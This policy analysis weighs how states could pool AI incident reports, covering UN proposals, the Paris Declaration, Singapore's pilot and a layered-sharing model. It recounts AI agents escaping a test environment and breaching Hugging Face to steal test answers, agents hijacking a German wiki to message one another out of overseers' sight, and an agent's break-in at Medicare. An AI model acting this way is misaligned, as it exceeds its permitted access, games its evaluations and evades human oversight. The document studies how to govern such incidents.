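Both objections apply more to regulation than to incident reports. A government can report an incident without handing over a model's weights or accepting limits on its companies. In September, the United States agreed to exchange alerts with China without doing either. It might also accept a voluntary UN format for reports, as long as the UN did not create a new regulator along with it.

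Guterres seems to have designed his latest proposal with this in mind. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Before the summit, Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation. Guterres also said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate the framework.

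### The September call

Norway and Finland launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Twenty states and the European Commission signed at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, and leaders of other countries can still add their names.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. Its signatories also want governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They want UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds.

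In the brief passage on incidents, "shared reporting" could mean that governments send one another reports or only that they use the same form. The signatories did not define "serious" or mention near misses. They were calling on governments in general, so they did not promise to share anything themselves.

The call's third part, an institution that sets and verifies standards, may also make the second part, sharing incident reports, harder to achieve. Such an institution comes close to what Kratsios rejects, so an American president could hardly sign the call even if he liked the idea of sharing reports. Norway and Finland could invite states to join only the work on incidents.

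Australia illustrates what signatories could contribute. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call two days before he disclosed the OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare. OpenAI had written to Australia directly, so Australia could describe the break-in to other signatories without asking the US government for permission.

### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October, Norway and Finland held an online meeting with the European Commission and 22 countries to discuss what should follow the September call. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made the most practical proposal, suggesting that interested countries start a trial of AI incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). They would first agree on categories of incident and on what each report should contain, then look for a secure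 way to collect and exchange the reports. After finding out what worked, they could consider a wider arrangement.

Wong took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He wanted to include near misses with AI, even those that no law requires anyone to report. He also wanted reports from the businesses, governments and other organisations that use the models, because most knowledge of the models' safety comes from their developers. A hospital, for example, might notice before the developer does that a model gives dangerous advice in Malay.

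Singapore has a direct interest in this because it relies on models that foreign companies build. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, warned that policymakers may have "limited visibility" of how such systems work when something goes wrong (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*). Two weeks before Wong spoke, officials from several countries met Anthropic and OpenAI behind closed doors at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore and asked them to report faster when AI systems carry out attacks and breaches (Ng, 2026, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*).

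Joining the pilot would be voluntary, and countries could protect commercial and security secrets. Smaller groups of countries from different regions would lead the work. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Users may not notice an AI incident that affects them, a problem that is rare in aviation reporting. A flight crew knows when two aircraft nearly collide, but the Philadelphia police and the Australian government learned of their incidents only from the developers. Users would be better at reporting failures they can see, such as deleted files, harmful advice or an agent that ignores an instruction to stop. The pilot project would still need developers to report hidden failures.

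### The Paris Declaration

Some of those developers joined the next coalition. On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but that the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

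The third section of the text, on information sharing, opens by describing policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories also call rapid alert systems essential to preventing one failure from setting off others.

The clause that follows, on incidents, is weaker. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other important early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between AI companies. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

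So the signatories have not agreed to create an incident pool, or even decided that they need one. The wording is stronger in other clauses, where policymakers "commit" to give whistleblowers confidential channels and developers commit to have ways of shutting down models under their control. Macron announced that everyone had made commitments on sharing alerts after serious incidents, which overstates the clause. The leaders in Paris were willing only to explore something like the platform he had described after the G7 summit in June.

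The clause is still an advance in one respect, because the Paris signatories name control incidents, which the Five Eyes ministers did not do in August. The signatories' term "precursor signals" could also cover near misses.

The French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc says it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism also applies to the incident clause, which has no threshold, deadline or penalty. But the voluntary system for reporting reactor faults has no penalties either; it relies on a standard form, national co-ordinators and an office that receives the reports. The Paris signatories have none of these, but could create them without agreeing on penalties.

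In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. If the EU required this, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign. But signing would commit them to little on incidents, so governments would need to strengthen that clause first.

### Who joined from the Global South

The first signatories of both texts came mostly from Europe. The table lists the states that signed the September call at its launch and those on the Dutch government's list for Paris.

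| Region | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Middle East, Türkiye and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Sierra Leone |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Singapore | Japan |
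| North America | Canada | Canada |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | None |

India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have more than two billion people, are on neither list. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call alongside Germany and Canada, so it included poorer states from the start, though two of Africa's 54 states can hardly represent the continent.

Some governments may have stayed away because they depend on others for their technology. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many countries in the Global South prioritise access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power over writing their own rules, and that they rely on the United States or China for that access. Such a government has little to gain from a text that neither power has signed. Others may have preferred the UN, where they have a vote, or China's organisation. It is hard to tell from their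 absence from a list which of these reasons mattered.

The states that did join have no formal say, because neither coalition has a body that votes. Those that signed the September call after its launch endorsed a finished text. Wong's pilot would give them more influence, because countries from several regions would write the incident categories together. Kenya, for instance, could insist that a report name the software a hospital needs to check. But a ministry with three AI specialists cannot send one to every working group, so countries with larger staffs would probably do most of the drafting. Each state has one vote at the UN, though small delegations also struggle to keep up with the meetings there.

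The promised benefits are also vague, and no plan yet guarantees a poorer state anything in return for its reports. The September signatories want countries in all regions to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. In Paris, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a public collection open to anyone, including states that had not signed. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity.

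Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to buy a company's models only if it got a "kill switch" that would cut off access to them in an emergency. Such a switch would make incident warnings much more useful to a small state, which could act on a warning in minutes without a large team of engineers. The switch would also cut off every hospital or ministry that relied on the model, so the government would need to know that the warning was sound.

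Poorer states have information to offer as well. The UN's scientific panel reports that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It encourages countries to test models in their own languages. An engineer in Nairobi might find that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, which a laboratory in California could easily miss. Admitting more members would improve coverage of such failures, if the new members could afford the tests.

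### Legitimacy and numbers

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body where the whole world has a seat. Membership gives governments a reason to accept a decision but does not ensure that they will. Eighty-six countries, including the United States, supported the New Delhi statement, partly because it required nothing of them.

A small group can also write rules that outsiders later accept. UN negotiators, for example, accepted much of the Budapest Convention's list of offences, though some outsiders still wanted a say in writing the rules.

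How much say outsiders expect probably depends on what a pool does. If it only sends warnings, a bank in Barbados will care mainly whether they are accurate and arrive in time. A pool of five countries could earn the bank's trust with a good record, especially if it also warned about its own members' companies. If the pool decides which models are too dangerous to run, the government of Barbados will want to know who made the decision and how to challenge it. At the Geneva session, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, said that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable". Her point is strongest when a pool decides which models can run.

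The coalitions have so far asked for very little authority, so they do not yet need much legitimacy. They would need more legitimacy if they took up Macron's idea of controlling access to markets, because companies and governments that had no part in writing the conditions for access could reasonably object to them.

### The case for starting with committed states

An open coalition that starts out too small can grow. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, examines a common worry that international agreements require less of each member as more states take part. It uses a mathematical model in which states want different amounts of cooperation. In the model, members tend to take on more demanding obligations if committed states write the agreement first and admit others later. This can hold even when the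 membership ends up large.

Suppose nine states want to share AI incident reports. Three would report every near miss, three would report only serious incidents, and three would report only disasters. If all nine write the rule together by majority vote, the middle three decide the outcome and the pool covers serious incidents. If they need consensus, it covers only disasters. But if the three most willing states start alone, they will agree to report near misses. The middle three may then join on those terms, because they value the other states' reports enough to accept reporting more than they would like. The last three may eventually make the same choice.

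The newcomers would by then outnumber the founders and could vote to relax the rule. The founders could prevent this by requiring a three-quarters majority for changes. The method works only if outsiders value membership enough to accept the existing terms, and if the founders can protect those terms afterwards.

Older arrangements give some support to starting with a small group and admitting more states later. A small group had already given the reporting system for reactor faults a purpose and a method before the system opened to the Soviet Union and its allies. But a small group may also stay small, as the Five Eyes have.

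The UN usually takes the opposite approach, getting all states to agree on a modest text and strengthening it later. Guterres's framework would follow this pattern. This approach avoids the resentment that a closed drafting group can cause, which the 1998 model does not measure, but it also lets a state that dislikes strong reporting duties resist them from the start.

### What willing states could actually share

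Downs and his colleagues were thinking of obligations that states can carry out themselves, such as cutting tariffs. If three states cut their tariffs, trade among them increases whatever the rest of the world does. But members of an incident pool can share only the reports they have, and the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign the September call. Costa Rica's co-chair noted that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while the rest of the world produced 13. Even if every other country joined the call, its members would account for only about 12 per cent of these models. The founders would therefore have few incidents to report, even if they agreed to report every near miss.

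The willing states would do better than that figure suggests, because incident reports also reach governments outside the country where the model was built. The European Commission signed the September call, and its AI Office already receives reports of serious incidents from American developers. Britain signed in Paris, and its AI Security Institute tests American models. Governments such as Australia's hold the letters that companies send after a break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved in most of the known incidents of 2026, also signed in Paris and could report to the coalition directly.

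Each of these sources has limits. The AI Act requires the AI Office to protect companies' confidential information, so it could probably pass on only sanitised versions of many reports. The British institute's agreements with developers may restrict it similarly. The White House could also discourage American companies from telling foreign governments more than it wanted, and in June it showed that it could cut off the companies' foreign customers overnight. These sources also give the coalition much less information about Chinese developers than about American ones.

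Founders could try to bring the United States in early to fill these gaps, but an American administration that opposes global rules would probably ask for weaker reporting duties in return. Wong's pilot could let them postpone that choice. A dozen governments could agree on a form, exchange the reports they already hold and invite American companies to take part voluntarily, while leaving the question of an international institution to the UN.

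Such a pilot might in time collect reports that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily get alone. A business in Nairobi or Dubai could report failures of Chinese open-weight models that neither the developer nor American officials would otherwise hear about. Chinese officials would have a similar interest in how American models fail abroad. A coalition with good user reports from many countries would give both powers a reason to join on terms that others had written. The 1998 argument depends on outsiders having such a reason to join. The September signatories have not yet collected any reports.

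## Weighing leakage against coverage, and sharing in layers

The states that signed the September call have not yet pooled any AI incident reports, so the evidence on small and large pools comes from older pools that deal with other dangers. In the table below, a "silence" is a case where someone withheld information that other members needed.

| Pool | Members | What all see | What few see | Known leaks | Known silences | Rival bodies |
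|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 5 states | Most signals intelligence, by default | NOFORN material, for Americans only | Delisle, Snowden, Teixeira | American reports to New Zealand after 1985 | Soviet-bloc intelligence sharing in the Cold War |
| NATO | 32 states | Assessments with disguised sources | Reports shared in pairs and small groups | Simm | Most reports that rest on a single source | Warsaw Pact, 1955 to 1991 |
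| Nuclear accident treaty and fault reports | 132 states and four organisations; 37 countries in the fault system | Short notice of an accident | Fault reports, behind passwords | None widely known | Ruthenium in 2017, Nyonoksa in 2019 | None |
| International Health Regulations | 196 states before the American withdrawal | Declared emergencies | Early notifications, which WHO at first keeps to itself | Recordings of WHO officials complaining about China | China's first weeks of Covid-19 | American agreements with single countries |
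| Microsoft's MAPP | About 100 companies | A description of each flaw before the patch | Fuller details, days or weeks ahead | DPTech in 2012; suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025 | What members tell their own governments | Chinese state databases of flaws |

Pools that carry secrets have leaked whether they had five members or a hundred. Failures to report do the most damage where members report on themselves, and China and Russia kept quiet as full members. The nuclear treaty has no famous leak, largely because governments send its notices to spread the information. A pool's contents seem to matter at least as much as its membership. The last column is less useful because the Warsaw Pact was a response to a military alliance rather than to its intelligence sharing, and the clearest rival body, the UN cybercrime convention, followed a treaty on police work.

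### A simple model

Suppose each of n members has the same yearly probability p of leaking something serious, independently of the others. The probability that no member leaks in a year is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent for five members, 27.5 per cent for 32 and 85.6 per cent for 193.

The 1 per cent leak rate is an assumption, but the Five Eyes record gives a rough check on it. Delisle, Snowden and Teixeira were responsible for three large leaks in about 70 years of five-country membership, or 0.9 per cent per member per year. The true rate must be higher, since there were other lapses and some spies are never caught.

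A pool's net value is its coverage minus H times the chance of a leak, where H is the harm of a leak relative to the value of full coverage. An H of 0.5 means that a leak does half as much harm as a year of complete reporting does good. This comparison assumes that five allies would cover 75 per cent of incidents, which is roughly the American share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and that a universal pool would cover them all. The five-member pool is then worth 0.75 − 0.049H and the universal pool 1 − 0.856H, so the universal pool is worth more only if H is below about 0.31.

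A pool the size of NATO would never be the best choice if its 32 members covered 80 per cent of incidents. It beats the five-member pool only when H is below 0.22, and at that level the universal pool beats them both. Adding 27 allies increases the risk considerably but brings in few extra developers.

All these inputs are illustrative. Changing them one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the assumptions | Universal pool wins if H is below |
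|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Each member leaks with a probability of 0.1% | 1.47 |
| Each member leaks with a probability of 3% | 0.29 |
| One member of both pools leaks with a probability of 5% | 0.32 |
| Leaks cluster, so 193 members carry the risk of 40 | 0.89 |
| A hostile member of the universal pool exploits what it reads | 0.26 |
| The universal pool receives only 90% of reports | 0.19 |
| Reach counts for half the value, and the five warn only themselves | 0.76 |
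| Reach counts for half the value, and the five warn every state | 0.15 |

Giving members different chances of leaking changes little if the most careless one is the United States, because it belongs to both pools. Correlation between members' leaks matters more. Governments buy much of the same software, so one break-in can expose several of them at once. Leaks then cluster, leaving more years without any, which helps the larger pool. But a cluster of leaks could also do more harm than a single one, so H might rise.

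A hostile member can exploit a pool's reports without a leak, because membership entitles it to read them. If the American and Chinese governments both belonged to a universal pool, for example, each could use what it found in the other's reports. The model can represent this access as a leak that is certain to happen.

The least certain input is the universal pool's coverage. In the model, members report as much to 193 governments as they would to five. If a wider readership made them hold back more than a quarter of incidents, the small pool would be better no matter how little harm a leak did. The nuclear and health records suggest that governments do hold back, but don't show how much.

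The number of exposed states that receive a warning can determine which arrangement does better. If every state is exposed to a danger, a five-member pool that warns only its members reaches 2.6 per cent of them. A pool of the same size that reliably warned every state would be very hard to improve on.

A universal pool can leak less often than an allied one if fewer people can read its files. Suppose each person with access to a file has a 0.02 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. An allied network with 5,000 readers would then have a 63 per cent chance of a leak each year, compared with only 7 per cent for a universal pool with two named readers per state. This calculation covers careless or disloyal individuals, but limiting readers does not protect against a hostile government, which needs only one reader to obtain the file.

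### Why layers do better

The model so far uses a single value of H for a whole report, but a leaked remedy does far less harm than a leaked flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose the warning and the remedy provide 60 per cent of a report's value and would cause harm of 0.05 if they leaked. The technical detail provides the other 40 per cent and would cause harm of 1. With the original 1 per cent leak rate, a universal pool that shares everything is worth 0.10 and a five-member pool that does the same is worth 0.70. A layered pool that sends the warning and remedy to all 193 states and the detail to five is worth 0.81.

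The scores depend on the numbers used, but in theory a layered pool never does worse than either simple pool, because each part can go to whichever group of readers gives the better score. In practice, officials cannot always separate the parts cleanly, and states that receive only the warning may report less. In this example, the layered pool scores higher than the five-member pool as long as it still receives reports of about 82 per cent of incidents.

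### Who would get what

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July 2026 commentary by Arnold and Llerena, suggests that companies send a simple notice first and a thorough report once they have dealt with the incident. An international pool could follow the same order.

| Layer | Who receives it | What it contains | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | A contact office in every participating state, the victim, and the maker of any affected software | Type of incident, whether it is continuing, what to check, what to do now | Within 24 hours of assessment | The pool's duty officer, who consults the supplier but does not need its consent |
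| Sanitised version | Every participating state, then the public | Harm, general cause, signs of intrusion, remedy | Within 15 days | The supplier drafts it; the pool's office issues its own if the draft is late |
| Technical file | The developer, the software maker, the victim's engineers and a short list of named testers | Full cause, exploitable weakness, relevant logs | At once to those making repairs; to other engineers after the fix | The supplier, until the fix or for 90 days at most |

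The 24 hours come from the health regulations and the 15 days from California's law. Ninety days is how long Google's security researchers normally give a software maker before they publish a flaw. Governments could choose other figures, but the supplier's control over the technical file needs an end date.

States also need a way to appeal when information is withheld from them. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company's leadership knew for weeks before it said anything publicly. Suppose the United States had filed a report on the wiki and put all of it in the technical file. A German official who heard a rumour could ask a panel of three cleared reviewers, none of them from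 the United States or Germany, to read the file. Within 72 hours the panel would tell Germany whether a German system was involved and release the information the system's owner needed. If the United States refused to open the file, the panel would tell every member.

The supplier could also appeal, for instance if a notice blamed the wrong company. The notice would stay in circulation, marked as disputed by a member, because a delayed warning is of little use.

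### Tiers of countries or tiers of documents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed layers that sort countries rather than documents. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), which contains the proposal, discusses the ten-member network that formed without China in November 2024, not a system for incident reports.

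In the network Adan and colleagues proposed, core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute. They would vote, lead working groups and read everything the network shared. That access would require strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose governments were just starting work on AI safety, would read selected material and watch decisions without voting. Observers could include other governments, universities and companies, which would join particular projects. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, so they suggested bringing in specific Chinese researchers, university centres and technical organisations as associates or observers.

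Tiers of countries make sense for a network that develops test methods, where the members with the most expertise do most of the work, but they suit incident reports less well. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital in an observer country, the hospital's engineers need more of the file than most core members do. A pool that shared documents based on who needs them could give the hospital the technical file without moving its government to a higher tier.

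Some of the IAPS proposal would still apply. Adan and colleagues suggest a clearing house with secure procedures, like those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. They also warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results will be shared more widely, which is a good reason to keep the list of named testers short. Their secretariat would be a problem, though, because they expected the American and British institutes to hold its permanent seats, with other members rotating. In an incident pool, an American official might then decide whether to send a notice about an American company, so the duty officer should come from a country with no stake in the incident.

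### When to pass a report on

The duty officer would also need a threshold, which the eight tests of Gomez and colleagues could provide. The officer would ask whether AI helped to cause the incident, whether it falls in an excluded field such as military use, and whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents. The officer would also ask whether the harm is severe, whether containing it requires other countries, and whether it causes irreversible harm across borders. Finally, the officer would check for near misses and for triggers of immediate escalation, such as loss of control.

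The three outcomes fit a layered pool fairly well. Escalation would trigger a first notice and open a technical file, while an alert would need only a sanitised version. After a discard, nobody would send anything, but the office should keep a short record, because the test for shared causes depends on knowing about earlier incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Any one image might rate a two or three on their five-point severity scale, but together they rate a four or five.

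The tests work less well for continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A threshold based on cross-border harm would be met every day, so Gomez and colleagues would escalate only when the rate changed abnormally. Any threshold also depends on incidents being reported, and they find that developers can see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them.

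Current legal deadlines do not cover some incidents that governments in a pool would want to hear about. TNW notes that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the agents had no direct access to the internet. Without being told to, they found a way out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

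OpenAI's own technical report described several earlier signs, missed or not acted on, that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose model it was. According to Paganini's (2026) summary of a Reuters investigation, OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained "several inaccuracies"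 but did not specify them.

In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. By then it had told the maker of the flawed software, and it later said it was notifying the owners of other online services whose accounts the agents had used.

European Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. California did not require a report. An official from the governor's emergency office told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain that only one category in the law does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk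 of catastrophe.

British ministers may have heard privately, but weeks later, on 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the AI minister which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. That month OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

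### The same breach in three pools

A restricted allied pool would not have solved the most urgent problem, which was that neither the victim nor the source knew of the other's involvement. Both companies are American, and the FBI had Hugging Face's report. If the FBI had asked the main American laboratories whether they had agents running that weekend, it might have saved several days without involving another government.

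The allies could have helped with the analysis. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 instances of two models taking unsanctioned action in its own hacking tests, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was Claude Mythos 5. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the Hugging Face breach. British and American testers could have compared these incidents with the breach in confidence to see whether the same behaviour was behind both. But a Five Eyes pool would have left out the European Commission, which OpenAI had already briefed, and would have warned others only if its members chose to.

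A universal pool would have sent every government a notice, much of it repeating Hugging Face's public advice of 16 July to replace access tokens and check accounts for recent activity. The notice would still have been useful to officials who had not seen that advice. But the software maker was still working on a fix on 21 July. If the pool had sent the technical details to 193 governments that day, any of them with a hacking service could have used the flaw against other organisations that ran the software. Members would probably have foreseen this and left the details out, so engineers who could have helped would not have seen them either.

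A layered pool could have started sharing information before the breach. Under the eight tests, the warning signs in May and June would probably have counted as a near miss. Other laboratories, and governments that run their own tests, would have received a sanitised report that agents at a large developer had found ways around network restrictions. They could then have checked their own test environments. The warning would have helped only with tests not yet run.

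After 13 July, the duty officer would have sent a first notice based on Hugging Face's report and asked every developer to search its logs. Once OpenAI identified its agents, the breach would have met the test for loss of control, regardless of how much harm it caused. The technical file would have gone to the two companies, the software maker and the named testers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and the British institute published its findings five days later. By then the office would have known of three organisations whose test agents had reached real systems, and it could have looked for a common cause. But the British institute had left internet access on, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out, so the sanitised version would have needed more than one remedy.

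European law would allow some of this exchange. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission and EU member states share confidential information with authorities in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. The AI Office could therefore give British or American testers more than a sanitised version.

The pool's office could also have vouched for the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access for defenders only after discovering its own part in the breach. A duty officer who could confirm the company's identity might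 have arranged that access within hours.

All of this depends on OpenAI recognising the early signs and reporting them. OpenAI already belonged to one pool that might have accepted such a report, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement between AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the agreement's three categories. None of them plainly describes a model that exceeds its instructions, though the dangerous capabilities category could be stretched to fit.

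Better domestic rules would give governments in a layered pool more to share. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early. Even these rules would miss some incidents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or a regulator, found the agents' messages on the German wiki.

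### Objections to layers

A layered pool creates second-class members. A government that receives notices but never the technical file may reasonably conclude that others do not trust it, and India's long refusal to join the Budapest Convention shows that such grievances can last. But Chinese security firms stayed in Microsoft's programme after Microsoft cut what it shared with them, so lower-tier membership can evidently still be worth having, although those firms had customers to protect and less national pride at stake than a government would.

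Giving the technical file to victims, wherever they are, would reduce the problem. Governments could also gain places on the list of named testers by training and vetting their own people. Most technical files would still go to a few rich countries with AI institutes, and a vote on the definitions would not change that. Resentment could plausibly lead to the pool losing about 18 per cent of its reports, the largest loss acceptable in the numerical example.

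Even a bare warning may tip off attackers, who learn a lot from hearing that a particular product has a flaw. Microsoft has found that they can now build an attack within hours. Hugging Face dealt with this by closing the holes before it published. The duty officer could follow a similar rule, telling recipients at once what to check and change but naming a product only when a fix or workaround existed, or when attackers were already using the flaw. However, an engineer in Jakarta can do little about a product that nobody will name. A warning to replace access tokens avoids this problem, but not every incident can be handled that way.

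It is harder to stop the few readers at the top from keeping everything to themselves. Officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much, and a supplier can describe almost any embarrassing fact as exploitable. Even trusted readers may see only what the supplier selects. For its own investigation, OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the breach, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May.

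The 90-day limit would help, as would a public serial number for every file. If the office opened 40 files in a year and published only 12 sanitised versions, a journalist or a member of parliament could ask about the other 28. The supplier could still avoid the count by never filing a report. A pool can't easily prevent that, but a domestic regulator may be able to. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. But the reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, and in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype it never released.
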